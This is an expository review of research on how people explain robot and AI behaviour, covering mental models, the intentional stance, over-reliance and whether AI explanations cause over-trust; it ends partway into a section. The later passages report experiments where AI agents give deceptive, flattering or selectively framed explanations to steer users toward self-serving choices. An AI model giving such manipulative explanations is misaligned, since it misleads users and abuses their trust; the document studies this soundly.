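# AI Explanations, Over-trust and Self-deception: When Users' Accounts Do Not Match the System

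## How people explain what a machine does

Robots and AI systems now do many things without a person directing each step, and the people around them need some idea of why. Sometimes the system gives an explanation, but often it doesn't, and people supply their own. Researchers in human-robot interaction, explainable AI and psychology study how such explanations form, whether they accurately describe the machine, and how they affect what people do. They disagree about what to do about false explanations. Some hold that people form them when machines give no explanation, so machines should explain themselves. Others have found that explanations can lead people to trust a system more than its performance warrants. A third group doubts that an explanation has to match how the machine works to be useful.

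Most of this work concerns agents, which are robots or software systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. For example, a delivery robot carrying a parcel might stop silently on the threshold of an open office door. A woman in the corridor thinks it has seen her and wants to let her through. The man behind her thinks a wheel has jammed. A third person assumes that someone in a control room has halted it. In this example, all three are wrong. Sunlight on the metal door strip has interfered with a sensor, the software has marked the floor ahead as a possible drop, and the robot is computing another route.

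Each of the three has built a user-made account, an explanation that a person constructs for an agent's behaviour, with or without the agent's help. These accounts matter because people act on them. The woman will walk through the door, perhaps just as the robot sets off again, the man will push the robot, and the third person will look around for the operator. A situation similar to the woman's already occurs on roads. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes a "halting problem" in which self-driving cars stop for no evident reason. Other drivers cannot tell whether the car is yielding, and sometimes it moves off just as they do.

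### Mental models and theory of mind

A person's explanation of a single event draws on a mental model, their working picture of how a system operates and what it will do. People have very different mental models of the same kind of machine. In *More than just a Tool* (2024), a twelve-person study of delivery robots, one participant was sure the robot "had full perception" and should have stopped, while another expected that it would not understand if told the road was blocked.

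Much of people's mental model of a machine comes from experience with other people. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, point out that certain human abilities go together. A person who can ask "how are you?" can also understand the answer. A robot may ask this without being able to understand speech, but a listener will tend to assume it has the related abilities too.

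When people explain what a machine does, they use theory of mind, the ability to trace behaviour to mental states such as beliefs and desires. Psychologists test this ability with a false-belief task. An agent sees an object in one place, someone moves the object while the agent is away, and the participant predicts what the agent will do next. To predict correctly, the participant must attribute to the agent a belief that the participant knows is false.

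Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, adapted the task for a humanoid robot named Pepper. Their 155 participants watched a video in which a person distracted the robot and moved a ball from under a blue cup to a red one. About 19% attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. This is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about someone else's mind. Robots of this kind arguably have no such beliefs and act only on beliefs about things, such as where the ball is. Participants who made this mistake were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task.

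### The intentional stance

Mental-state attribution is explaining behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires or intentions to an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called doing this to predict what something will do the "intentional stance". He contrasted it with the design stance, which predicts behaviour from what a thing's makers built it to do. The woman at the door takes the intentional stance, while the man who suspects a jammed wheel is thinking about a failed mechanism.

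Whether the intentional stance is useful depends on the object. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, describe two standard cases. One can say that a thermostat wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature has dropped, but this predicts nothing that a plain description of the device would not. With a chess computer, Dennett argued, the only practical way to predict the next move is to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. On Thellman and Ziemke's reading of the field in 2019, researchers had largely not assessed where a given robot falls between these two cases.

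They also pull apart four questions that researchers had been running together:

- Do robots have minds?
- Do people think that robots have minds?
- Which mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- Does ascribing them help people predict what robots do?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Viewers can follow a cartoon by treating Donald Duck as angry without thinking that the drawing has feelings. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) makes the same point about Dennett's framework: someone can ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking that it really has them. So the woman's remark that the robot "wants to let me through" shows what she expects it to do, wrongly in this case, but not that she credits it with a mind. If she had thought "it believes there is a hole in the floor", she would have taken the same stance and predicted the robot's behaviour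 fairly well.

### What the evidence shows, and where it conflicts

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022), the widest survey of this research, reviewed 155 empirical studies from several disciplines. It found that people generally attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, though socially interactive behaviour appears to alter the pattern. Attribution also depends on the person's age and motivation, and on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. In a later brain-imaging experiment, *Beyond human-likeness*, 42 people played games against a human, two kinds of robot and a computer algorithm. Participants attributed more of a mind to the more human-like opponents, and an exploratory analysis suggested that how sociable an opponent seemed mattered at least as much.

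The review also found that studies that ask people what they think of a robot do not always agree with studies that record non-verbal behaviour or brain activity. One common explanation, which *The robotic mentalist* draws from earlier experiments, is that people have two kinds of response. Fast, unreflective attribution may work much the same for robots as for humans, with differences appearing when a questionnaire makes people stop and judge.

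Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, looked for unreflective attributions of mind without asking people about minds. They showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots and asked them to write the explanations they would expect it to give for its chores. Of the 1,800 answers, only four mentioned feelings, but many cited some mental capacity: 64% of those about a plain machine with a gripper arm, and 74% of those about a robot that looked almost human. An earlier study that asked about minds directly found that people attribute a mind to a robot only once it looks human enough. The contrast fits the idea that people have both an unreflective and a reflective response, but the coding was generous. It counted "The fridge was empty" as crediting the robot with perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as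 crediting it with a desire, though a person could write either about a machine they considered mindless.

Brain imaging does not clearly support the two-response account either. Abu Akel et al. (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, compared human with computer opponents and found that part of the brain network for inferring mental states responded more to the humans. *Reduced engagement within social brain architecture* (2026), a meta-analysis of such scans, also reports a weaker response to artificial agents. Reflection does not always make people more sceptical. Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, cite findings that people sometimes hesitate at first and attribute more of a mind to a machine after thinking about it. Studies of whether people see chatbots as conscious have used self-report alone,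 according to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), so they have had little chance of detecting a conflict between the two responses.

Claims about what users "believe" need care, because a questionnaire answer, a spontaneous remark and a brain scan may each reflect something different.

### What there is to be right about

An account of an agent's behaviour is true if it matches the agent's internal state, meaning whatever in the system produces that behaviour. An engineer can look up this state in a robot that plans with explicit goals. The software stores a goal (parcel to desk 12), a map that gives each patch of floor a probability of being unsafe, and a rule against crossing any patch above some limit. If the patch beyond the door strip has a probability of 0.6 and the limit is 0.3, the robot stops. "It believes there may be a drop and wants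 to avoid it" then fairly describes the stored probability and the rule. "It wants to let me through" matches nothing in the machine, unless someone programmed it to give way.

A neural network is harder to explain. It turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output through layers of simple units, whose numerical values are called activations. Anyone with access to the network can record every activation, but none is labelled "goal" or "belief". A concept can be spread over many units, and one unit can respond to several unrelated concepts. Two researchers could therefore agree on every activation and still disagree about whether the network represented a drop. They could test an interpretation by altering a pattern of activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. This gives evidence about what the pattern does but does not always settle what to call it.

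Many robots combine the two designs. If a neural network produced the figure of 0.6 from the camera image, we can explain clearly how that figure led the robot to stop, but much less clearly why the network produced it.

### Trust and reliance

Malle and colleagues treat trust as a set of expectations that another agent is reliable, competent, sincere or ethical. Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is the act of going along with what a system recommends or does. The two often occur together, but a tired clerk may accept a program's answer without trusting the program much, and someone who trusts a navigation app may still take the road they know. Over-trust is more confidence than a system's performance warrants, and over-reliance is accepting its output or action when it is wrong.

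Suppose the delivery robot now classifies the way ahead as blocked or clear at each of 100 doorways, and an attendant accepts or overrules each classification. The robot is right 80 times. The figures are invented.

| | Attendant accepts | Attendant overrules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot right | 72 (appropriate reliance) | 8 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| Robot wrong | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 (appropriate reliance) | 20 |
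| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This covers two of the four cells, or 72 + 8 = 80 decisions out of 100. The over-reliance rate is the share of the robot's errors that people accepted, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

A second attendant, who never looks up and accepts everything, also makes 80 appropriate decisions but over-relies in all 20 cases in which the system is wrong. The two attendants therefore get the same overall score. They differ in how many answers they accept, 84 for the first and 100 for the second, but we can't tell from those totals how many acceptances were mistakes. A study of whether explanations help therefore has to include cases in which the system is wrong and report them separately.

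It is unclear how far attributing mental states to a machine leads people to over-rely on it. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests only that it might. Thellman and Ziemke cite an experiment in which ascribing mental states to a self-driving vehicle affected people's willingness to trust it, but willingness to trust is an attitude, and measuring it would not by itself fill in any cell of the table.

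### Two ways to get a false account

A person can form a false account silently, as the three people at the door did. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) reports several real cases from a New York plaza, where hidden operators steered two wheeled trash barrels. People who had asked a barrel a question took its wobble for a yes, though bumpy ground had caused it. A girl who had just thrown something in read a technical delay as a refusal. When one barrel nudged the other to free it, a passer-by asked whether they were fighting. The argument that unexplained behaviour leads to self-deception starts from errors like these. In this literature, self-deception means misleading oneself through a false account one has made up, and it does not imply a wish to believe that account.

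People can also rely on an explanation that the machine provides. Suppose the robot in the doorway lights up a sign reading "Waiting for people to pass". If the sign draws on the planner's record of why the robot stopped, and the record supports the message, the explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes what produced the behaviour. If a separate program shows that message whenever the robot halts near a door, the explanation is post-hoc, meaning it is generated after the decision and possibly without tracing how the decision was made. A post-hoc explanation can still be correct, but the reader cannot tell from the wording whether it is. The same is true of the reasoning trace that a language model writes before its final answer.

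People made both errors in one field study. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stopped what looked like a delivery robot in front of a puddle on a university campus in Sydney. Anyone who bent down to a pair of lenses on the robot could read a message that it was unsure about the obstacle and wanted help. Many passers-by never did. The researchers interviewed 21 passers-by after they had walked on. Two had thought the robot was waving its flag as a greeting, and three had thought its beep was a call for attention or a warning to keep clear. People stepped in to help in 29 cases. They had read the message first in 27 of them, and most of them told the robot that it could go on.

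Their account was better informed, but it was also false. Four of the helpers said they had stepped in partly because their answer would help train the robot's algorithm. But the researchers were driving the robot by remote control and had staged its uncertainty, so no algorithm was choosing its path.

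## The argument that unexplained behaviour leads to self-deception

Several researchers have argued that robots should explain what they are doing because misreading them can put users at risk, although misreading a robot stopped at a puddle is usually harmless. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) gave an early version of this argument in *What Does the Robot Think?*. They wrote that people inevitably build mental models of the complex machines they deal with, and that if the models are wrong or inadequate "we run the risk of self deception or even harm".

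The three researchers reasoned that the human ability to understand others evolved among people and animals, so it may rest on assumptions that do not hold for machines. Designers therefore have a responsibility to make robots transparent, so that users can tell what a robot is doing and why. The researchers appealed to a British research council's principles, including the principle that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users. They were most concerned about care homes, hospitals and places where misunderstanding a robot could be dangerous.

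None of this defines self-deception. The body of *What Does the Robot Think?* instead uses the phrase "at risk of being deceived", which does not specify who does the deceiving. Wortham and colleagues also held that a person's theory of mind need not be entirely accurate as long as it predicts behaviour, so they worried about false accounts mainly when these led to wrong predictions. Their pilot study of 45 people tested whether a live display of a robot's decisions improved viewers' understanding of it, but did not measure self-deception or harm. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) repeated the warning word for word in *Improving robot transparency*, which reported further experiments.

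Two years later, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) used this warning to help justify research on robots and software agents that give reasons for their own behaviour, which they reviewed in *Explainable Agents and Robots*. In the introduction, they wrote that if an agent does not explain itself, users invent their own reasons for its behaviour, and these may not match what is going on inside it. They added that this increases the risk of self-deception, may make the interaction worse and could even endanger the user.

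Anjomshoae and colleagues cite little support for this passage. They cite Hellström and Bensch's *Understandable Robots* (2018) for the claim that people assume machines have mental states, but nothing for the made-up explanation, the self-deception or the danger. Their reference list includes *What Does the Robot Think?* and two other papers from the same group. However, they cite one of the three only for the term "transparency" and count the other two among the papers they reviewed. They probably took the warning from that group's work, since the wording is shared, though they do not credit it. Further on, they cite two works for a narrower claim, that people who lack a suitable mental model of an agent may have failed interactions with it.

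### The argument step by step

The 2019 argument has five steps:

1. People tend to suppose that agents have mental states, and they use these to make sense of what the agents do.
2. If an agent does not explain its behaviour, the user makes up an explanation.
3. That explanation does not necessarily reflect the agent's internal state.
4. The user is therefore at greater risk of self-deception, and the interaction may get worse.
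5. In some situations the misunderstanding may put the user in danger.

The claim that people ascribe mental states to agents (step 1) is empirical and has good support. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke reviewed 155 studies and found that people generally do this with robots, though less than with humans. The claim that users make up an explanation whenever they don't get one (step 2) is also empirical, but it is too strong. Some people who see a robot stop will form no view about why, and others will decide that they don't know. Step 2 also does not depend on step 1. The man who thought the delivery robot had jammed a wheel made up a false explanation without ascribing any mental state to the robot.

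Step 3 states only a possibility, so it would hold even if 99 out of 100 user-made accounts were correct. The warning about danger is also only a possibility, which a single accident would establish. Step 4 is a stronger claim, that silence increases the risk of self-deception. It compares agents that explain themselves with agents that don't, so only measurements of both could show it.

An example with invented figures shows why the comparison matters. Suppose 1,000 people meet a silent robot, 300 of them form a false account of it, 30 of those do something risky as a result, and three get hurt. Every step of the argument is then true, apart from the comparison in step 4. Now suppose the robot explains itself and only 200 people form a false account. If these 200 are more confident because the robot seems to have confirmed their account, 40 of them might do something risky and four might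 get hurt. Explanations would then have reduced false accounts but increased injuries. The figures could just as easily go the other way, and we can't tell from the five steps alone which to expect.

Anjomshoae and colleagues expect explanations to help users understand what an agent can and cannot do, and so improve safety. Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using other minds*, supports part of this. When a robot displayed or spoke about its internal processing, people who were new to it understood it significantly better. But the accuracy of their mental models did not rise above 59% in any of his experiments, so a robot that reports on itself can still leave people with a largely false account of it.

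### Hellström and Bensch's model of the mismatch

Hellström and Bensch, whom Anjomshoae and colleagues cite for their first step, also describe what an explanation should achieve. They define one agent's understanding of another as how much it knows about the other's state of mind, for the purpose of interacting with it successfully. A robot's "state of mind" here includes its goals, beliefs and intentions, as well as its perceptions, abilities and limitations.

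They write M_R for the robot's state of mind and m_R for the human's model of it. The mismatch between the two is |M_R − m_R|, a distance rather than a literal subtraction, and designers have to decide how to measure it for each application. At the office door, M_R includes a possible drop ahead and a search for another route. In the woman's m_R, the robot is waiting for her to pass, so the mismatch is large. The mismatch would shrink if she learned about the suspected drop.

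A communicative action is anything an agent does to increase another agent's knowledge of its state of mind, such as a sentence, a light, a gesture or a blast of the horn. The robot cannot directly observe m_R, the human's model of the robot's mind, so it has to infer it. According to the abstract of *Understandable robots*, communicative actions aim to reduce the mismatch between the robot's mind and the robot's estimate of the human's model. If the estimate is wrong, the robot may stay silent when the user badly needs to know something.

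Hellström and Bensch illustrate the model with a self-driving car. A pedestrian is approaching the road and, given the traffic, the car is not going to slow down. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The car detects that the pedestrian is entering the road and infers that he believes it will slow down.
2. It compares this belief with its own intention, finds a mismatch and determines that it needs to communicate.
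3. It selects two communicative actions, honking and flashing its headlights.
4. The pedestrian takes these to mean that the car will not slow down and expects him not to cross.
5. He judges that the car's picture of him is now about right, so he sends no signal back.

The car can detect that a pedestrian is wrong about its braking only if it has a second-order theory of mind, which means that it estimates what he believes the car will do. A simpler car would assume that every pedestrian is going to cross. A car with a first-order theory of mind would infer whether this pedestrian is going to cross, but would not estimate what he expects the car to do.

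The example works because the pedestrian reads the signal correctly. In many places drivers also flash their headlights to give way, and a pedestrian who read the flash that way would become more confident that he could cross. If the car then updated its estimate as though he had understood, it would record a mismatch of zero just as he stepped in front of it. The car could also remove the mismatch by braking, which would change M_R to fit what the pedestrian already believes.

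Hellström and Bensch's second example, a robotic forklift that projects light patterns on a warehouse floor, shows how crude a working measure of mismatch can be. In the simplest version, the designers treat the mismatch as always too large, so the forklift displays its planned path all the time. In a more selective version, the forklift extrapolates each person's movement and counts the mismatch as large only if the two paths would collide. It then displays the predicted point of collision. This version assumes that anyone on a collision course has misunderstood the forklift, but neither version estimates what the person believes about it.

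The model tells designers what to reduce, but it is not in itself evidence that reducing it makes people safer.

### Later attempts to estimate the mismatch

Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, quantify the mismatch. They describe the robot's beliefs, goals and plans as a network of probabilities, and an estimate of the user's model of the robot as a second network of the same form. If the second network gives probability p to the robot's actual plan and beliefs, the mismatch is −log p, which is zero when the user is certain and right. If a user considers four possibilities equally likely, p is 0.25 and the mismatch is 2 bits, using logarithms to base 2. If the robot then says something that raises p to 0.8, the mismatch falls to about 0.32 bits.

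The robot can then calculate which statement would reduce the mismatch most. A statement about an action that is not in the plan scores minus infinity, which rules out false statements. The best statements describe actions that occur in the robot's actual plan and in few of the alternatives. These actions tend to come near the end of a plan, when the robot reaches its goal. A listener learns more from "I will grab a red circle" than from "I will navigate to the central corridor", which could begin almost any plan.

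Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten people, who each saw 12 warehouse scenarios on a screen. As the robot's statements appeared one by one, participants tried to pick its goal from three options. When the most informative statements came first, 85% of their predictions were correct after a fifth of the plan, or about two statements. Participants needed half the plan to do as well when the robot listed its actions from last to first, and nearly all of it when the robot used the usual first-to-last order.

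The method assumes that the user already knows what kind of thing the robot is. Participants had a thorough introduction, and the right answer was always on the list, so they were uncertain about the robot but had no deep misconception about it. The woman at the door did have one, because "it wants to let me through" would not have been among the robot's possible goals. Persiani and Hellström argue that designers could handle such users by building one larger model containing both the robot's real options and those users imagine, but they did not try this in their study.

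In the car example, a designer needs to estimate what pedestrians believe. Tzigieras (2025) modelled these beliefs in a doctoral thesis and found that they depend on a vehicle's speed, time to arrival and past movement. The model's predictions correlated fairly well with pedestrians' average beliefs, but were poor when the vehicle kept a constant speed. A car that is not going to brake may well keep a constant speed, so the estimate is least reliable when Hellström and Bensch's car would need it. Tzigieras suggests that when a vehicle is far away, people rely more on prior knowledge and expectations about the situation, which a model based on the vehicle's movement would miss.

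Another approach is to watch how the user behaves. Kumar, Edan and Bensch (2026), in *Enhancing Robot Understandability*, had 36 people interact with a robot and looked for behaviour that indicated a mismatch. They then used the results to train hidden Markov models, which estimate a hidden state from a sequence of observable signs. A robot with such a model could keep estimating the mismatch during an interaction and adapt its behaviour to reduce it. The study also found that interactions were more efficient and successful when the mismatch was smaller, even if the robot's instructions were vague or short. This is some evidence that false accounts make interaction worse, although the study was exploratory and its robot was not silent.

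Asking users whether they understand the robot would be simpler, but their answers may be misleading. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) treat the accuracy of a person's mental model and the person's sense of understanding as separate measures, and hypothesise that they can diverge. Someone who confidently believes a false account of the robot would presumably say they understood it very well.

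### Whether "self-deception" is the right word

Philosophers usually mean something narrower by self-deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006, revised 2023), almost everything about it is disputed, but at a minimum the self-deceived person acquires and keeps a false belief because of some motive or emotion, despite evidence against it. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a business owner who has seen her balance sheets and heard her customers complain, but takes out a loan anyway, convinced that profits will come soon. She has the information she needs, but her wish for the business to succeed biases how she interprets it.

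On the traditional view, self-deception resembles lying to someone else, so the owner must know that the business is failing and intend to make herself believe otherwise. That seems to require her to hold two contradictory beliefs and to fall for a trick she is knowingly playing on herself. Many philosophers now drop the intention and keep the motive. Alfred Mele's account is the best known of this kind. In its original form, it takes four conditions to be enough for self-deception:

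- The belief is false.
- The person treats the relevant evidence in a way that some motive has biased.
- This biased treatment causes the belief.
- The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief better.

The woman at the door meets only the first condition. She had no stake in why the robot stopped, and nothing she could see pointed to a sensor fault. A building manager who chose the robots and receives their fault reports every morning would be in a different position. If he came to believe that the robots stop in doorways out of courtesy because he didn't want the purchase to look foolish, he would be self-deceived in the philosophers' sense. Most of the people Wortham, Anjomshoae and their colleagues had in mind are like the woman, and "error" would describe their beliefs better than "self-deception".

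However, replacing "self-deception" with "error" would lose some meaning. "Self-deception" implies that the user made up the falsehood, while "error" also covers someone who believes a misleading sign on a robot and so got the falsehood from the machine or its designer. "Error" also draws attention away from the user's motives, which sometimes play a part. The review of 155 studies found that a person's motivation affects how readily they attribute mental states to robots. A lonely owner, for example, may well want to believe that a robot is fond of them.

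Self-deception also differs from a simple mistake in its persistence. Roşu (2023) points out in *Agency After the Fact* that a person who gives up a false belief when contrary evidence arrives was simply mistaken. This suggests that researchers could tell the two apart by informing the user about the sensor fault and seeing whether they keep their account. Roşu argues that people protect beliefs that explain a great deal for them. An owner who has for years interpreted a robot's behaviour as affection might therefore explain the fault away, while the woman at the door would probably accept it.

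The philosophical sense of self-deception fits the rest of the argument badly. Van Leeuwen holds self-deceivers partly responsible for the consequences because he thinks self-deception is like bad posture, which nobody intends but people can notice and correct. Wortham and colleagues, however, wanted to place the responsibility on designers. This sense also fits badly with their remedy. Explanations supply missing information, but the business owner already had the information and misread it, so explanations would often fail to help users who deceived themselves as she did. The case for explanations is stronger if most users are mistaken rather than self-deceived, and the term "false user-made account" describes such a mistake and makes clear where the falsehood came from.

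### What the 2019 review found

Anjomshoae and colleagues' own review could not settle whether unexplained behaviour leads people to deceive themselves. They started with 303 papers and kept 62, all published between 2008 and 2018, and included only work in which an agent explicitly communicated an explanation. Individual studies may have included an agent that gave no explanation for comparison, but the review does not report how often people made up false accounts of such an agent.

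The evidence that explanations work was also thin. In 32% of the papers, the researchers had not evaluated their explanations. In 59% they had run a user study, often with a relatively simple scenario, and in 9% they had used only an algorithmic measure. When the reviewers graded how well each paper stated and analysed its results, they rated 12 papers good and 27 poor.

In 39 of the 62 papers, the explanations were not based on any theory from social science or psychology. Most of the others drew on folk psychology, which explains behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, or on theory of mind more generally. Only 16% of the papers adapted explanations to the individual user, although Hellström and Bensch's model requires the robot to estimate what a particular person believes. In four papers the explanations were post-hoc, and a user who accepts such an explanation may replace their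 own false account with another false one from the machine.

The review also lists why researchers wanted agents to explain themselves. The most common reason was transparency, given in 28 papers. This overlaps with preventing false accounts, which has no category of its own. Trust came next, in 22 papers. Many of these researchers hoped explanations would increase trust, which is an improvement only when people trust the system less than they should.

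## The case that explanations themselves cause over-trust

The hope that explanations would increase trust also shaped the field of explainable AI. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a large programme on it in 2016, and user trust was the programme's central objective, according to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. But several experiments suggest that explanations raise trust in wrong answers as readily as in right ones.

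The argument is strongest for people who can't check the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually has to look for signs that the answer is reliable. When a person answers, being able to give reasons is a fairly good sign. A mechanic who can explain why the brakes squeal probably knows something about brakes. But a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer almost as easily as for a right one, so its explanation is much weaker evidence than the mechanic's. Users who give both the same weight will accept more of the model's answers, including more of the wrong ones, without getting any better at telling which are right.

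An overall score can hide this. Suppose the delivery robot starts giving reasons, and the attendant who made 80 appropriate decisions out of 100 now accepts 78 of its 80 right classifications and 15 of its 20 wrong ones (these figures are also invented). He now makes 83 appropriate decisions, but his over-reliance rate has risen from 60% to 75%. When a system is usually right, making people more likely to accept its output, right or wrong, can improve their score while making them worse at catching its errors.

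### Why an explanation might be convincing in itself

People sometimes respond to the form of a reason without attending to its content. The psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 1978. An experimenter with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. About 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the experimenter was in a rush, and 93% when told "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. Psychologists call such an explanation "placebic" because it resembles a real one as a placebo resembles a drug.

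When the person had twenty pages to copy, though, the empty reason worked no better than no reason (24% agreed in both cases), while saying they were in a rush still helped. People apparently listened more closely when agreeing would inconvenience them more. Many chatbot users are short of time or knowledge, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites related findings that superficial features of an explanation influence such people more.

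Another mechanism is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named it in 2002, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after they had to write out, step by step, how each device worked. Someone who reads an AI's explanation rarely has to reproduce it, so they may never discover the gaps in their understanding. Applying the illusion to AI in this way is an inference, but Kim and colleagues saw something like it when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses included a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, especially when it set them out in steps or cited sources. Those who firmly disagreed all knew a lot about language models.

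Fluency may strengthen both effects. Developers train language models partly on which responses people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Models therefore learn to write explanations that readers find satisfying, whether or not the answer is right. Kim and colleagues point out that the properties that make an explanation clear and compelling may also lead people to over-rely on it.

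However, people respond at least partly to an explanation's content, not only to its presence. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated how true each of 20 statements was, received feedback from an AI and could then revise their rating. Some of the feedback was deceptive. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than wrong "true" or "false" labels alone. But participants found an explanation less credible when its reasoning did not support its conclusion.

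### Early experiments and a test with a language model

By 2020, many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined eight of these studies and found that in every one, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. In one study, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. Explanations could have produced such a gain simply by making people defer to the AI more.

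Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions.

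The AI's help was useful, but the explanations added no measurable benefit. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its preferred answer. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

This flat average combined opposite changes. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Researchers often cite this study for the claim that explanations cause over-trust, but the book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about those, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this AI made mistakes on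 reviews that most people found easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed these mistakes and become more wary.

They also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which gave reasons for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate, perhaps because people can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzed the experiment and found that participants lost little by relying on the AI too much or too little overall. It suggests designing explanations to help people tell which recommendations are likely to be wrong.

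Kim and colleagues tested this with language models. In their main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional model called "Theta", which was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answer with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

When there were no links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Participants who saw an explanation were also more confident when they accepted or rejected a wrong answer. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 28% with an explanation. This may be the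 more serious effect, since a follow-up question is one of the few ways a user could discover the error.

These results support the claim that explanations increase over-reliance, but participants also answered more questions correctly overall, 47.7% compared with 44.5%, because acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers and by less than 5 for wrong ones. The smaller rise for wrong answers may be partly because their acceptance was already high and had less room to increase.

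Participants also noticed some bad explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil, for instance, gave the country's population as 213 million, about half the 430 million it gave for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions came from only three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

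Links to sources were more useful than explanations. When shown without an explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 68.2%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. But the links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might simply make a response look more trustworthy.

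### Route advice with almost no content

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, used findings about what people like in an explanation to mislead people. Their 50 participants looked at maps showing several routes, each marked with a journey time, and chose a route. An AI agent then recommended a route, and they chose again. The recommended route served the agent's own interests, as it might if a shop owner had paid for traffic to pass the shop, and was usually longer. Masters and colleagues describe the agent's explanations as essentially meaningless.

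The agents differed in how they explained themselves:

- The exhaustive agent wrote at length about topography, traffic signals and the like without adding any useful information. Everything it wrote was true.
- The contrastive agent compared its route only with slower ones.
- The statistical agent discussed general formulas relating time to distance and speed.
- The sociable agent flattered the user, for example by praising their "discerning taste".

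Forty-four participants (88%) switched to the recommended route at least once. Participants switched more than 43% of the time with both the exhaustive and the contrastive agent, compared with 15% for the statistical agent and 18% for the sociable one. The two most misleading agents were also the most popular. When participants could choose an agent to install in their car, 40% picked the exhaustive one, 38% picked the contrastive one and only 12% wanted no agent.

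The 88% figure counts anyone who switched at least once across a series of choices, so it makes switching sound more common than it was. Someone with a 20% chance of switching each time would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten choices. The rates for each agent are more informative, and they don't suggest that just any explanation will persuade people, since people mostly ignored the explanations from the statistical and sociable agents. The contrastive agent's explanation had some substance, since it made a true comparison, but it left out the routes that would have undermined that comparison.

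Masters and colleagues then tested a plain agent, "Agent X", which still recommended the wrong route but gave no explicit explanation. It changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time. However, it also showed a standard table ranking the routes by speed, so anyone who read the table could see that the recommended route was not the fastest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing the explanation from the effect of showing the speed ranking. That would have required an agent that gave a bare recommendation in the original layout. The researchers favour agents that present information without recommending anything, an approach close to what other researchers call evaluative AI.

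### Exam problems that users could not check

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* and the route study, participants could sometimes work out for themselves that the AI was wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested what explanations do when people mostly can't. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

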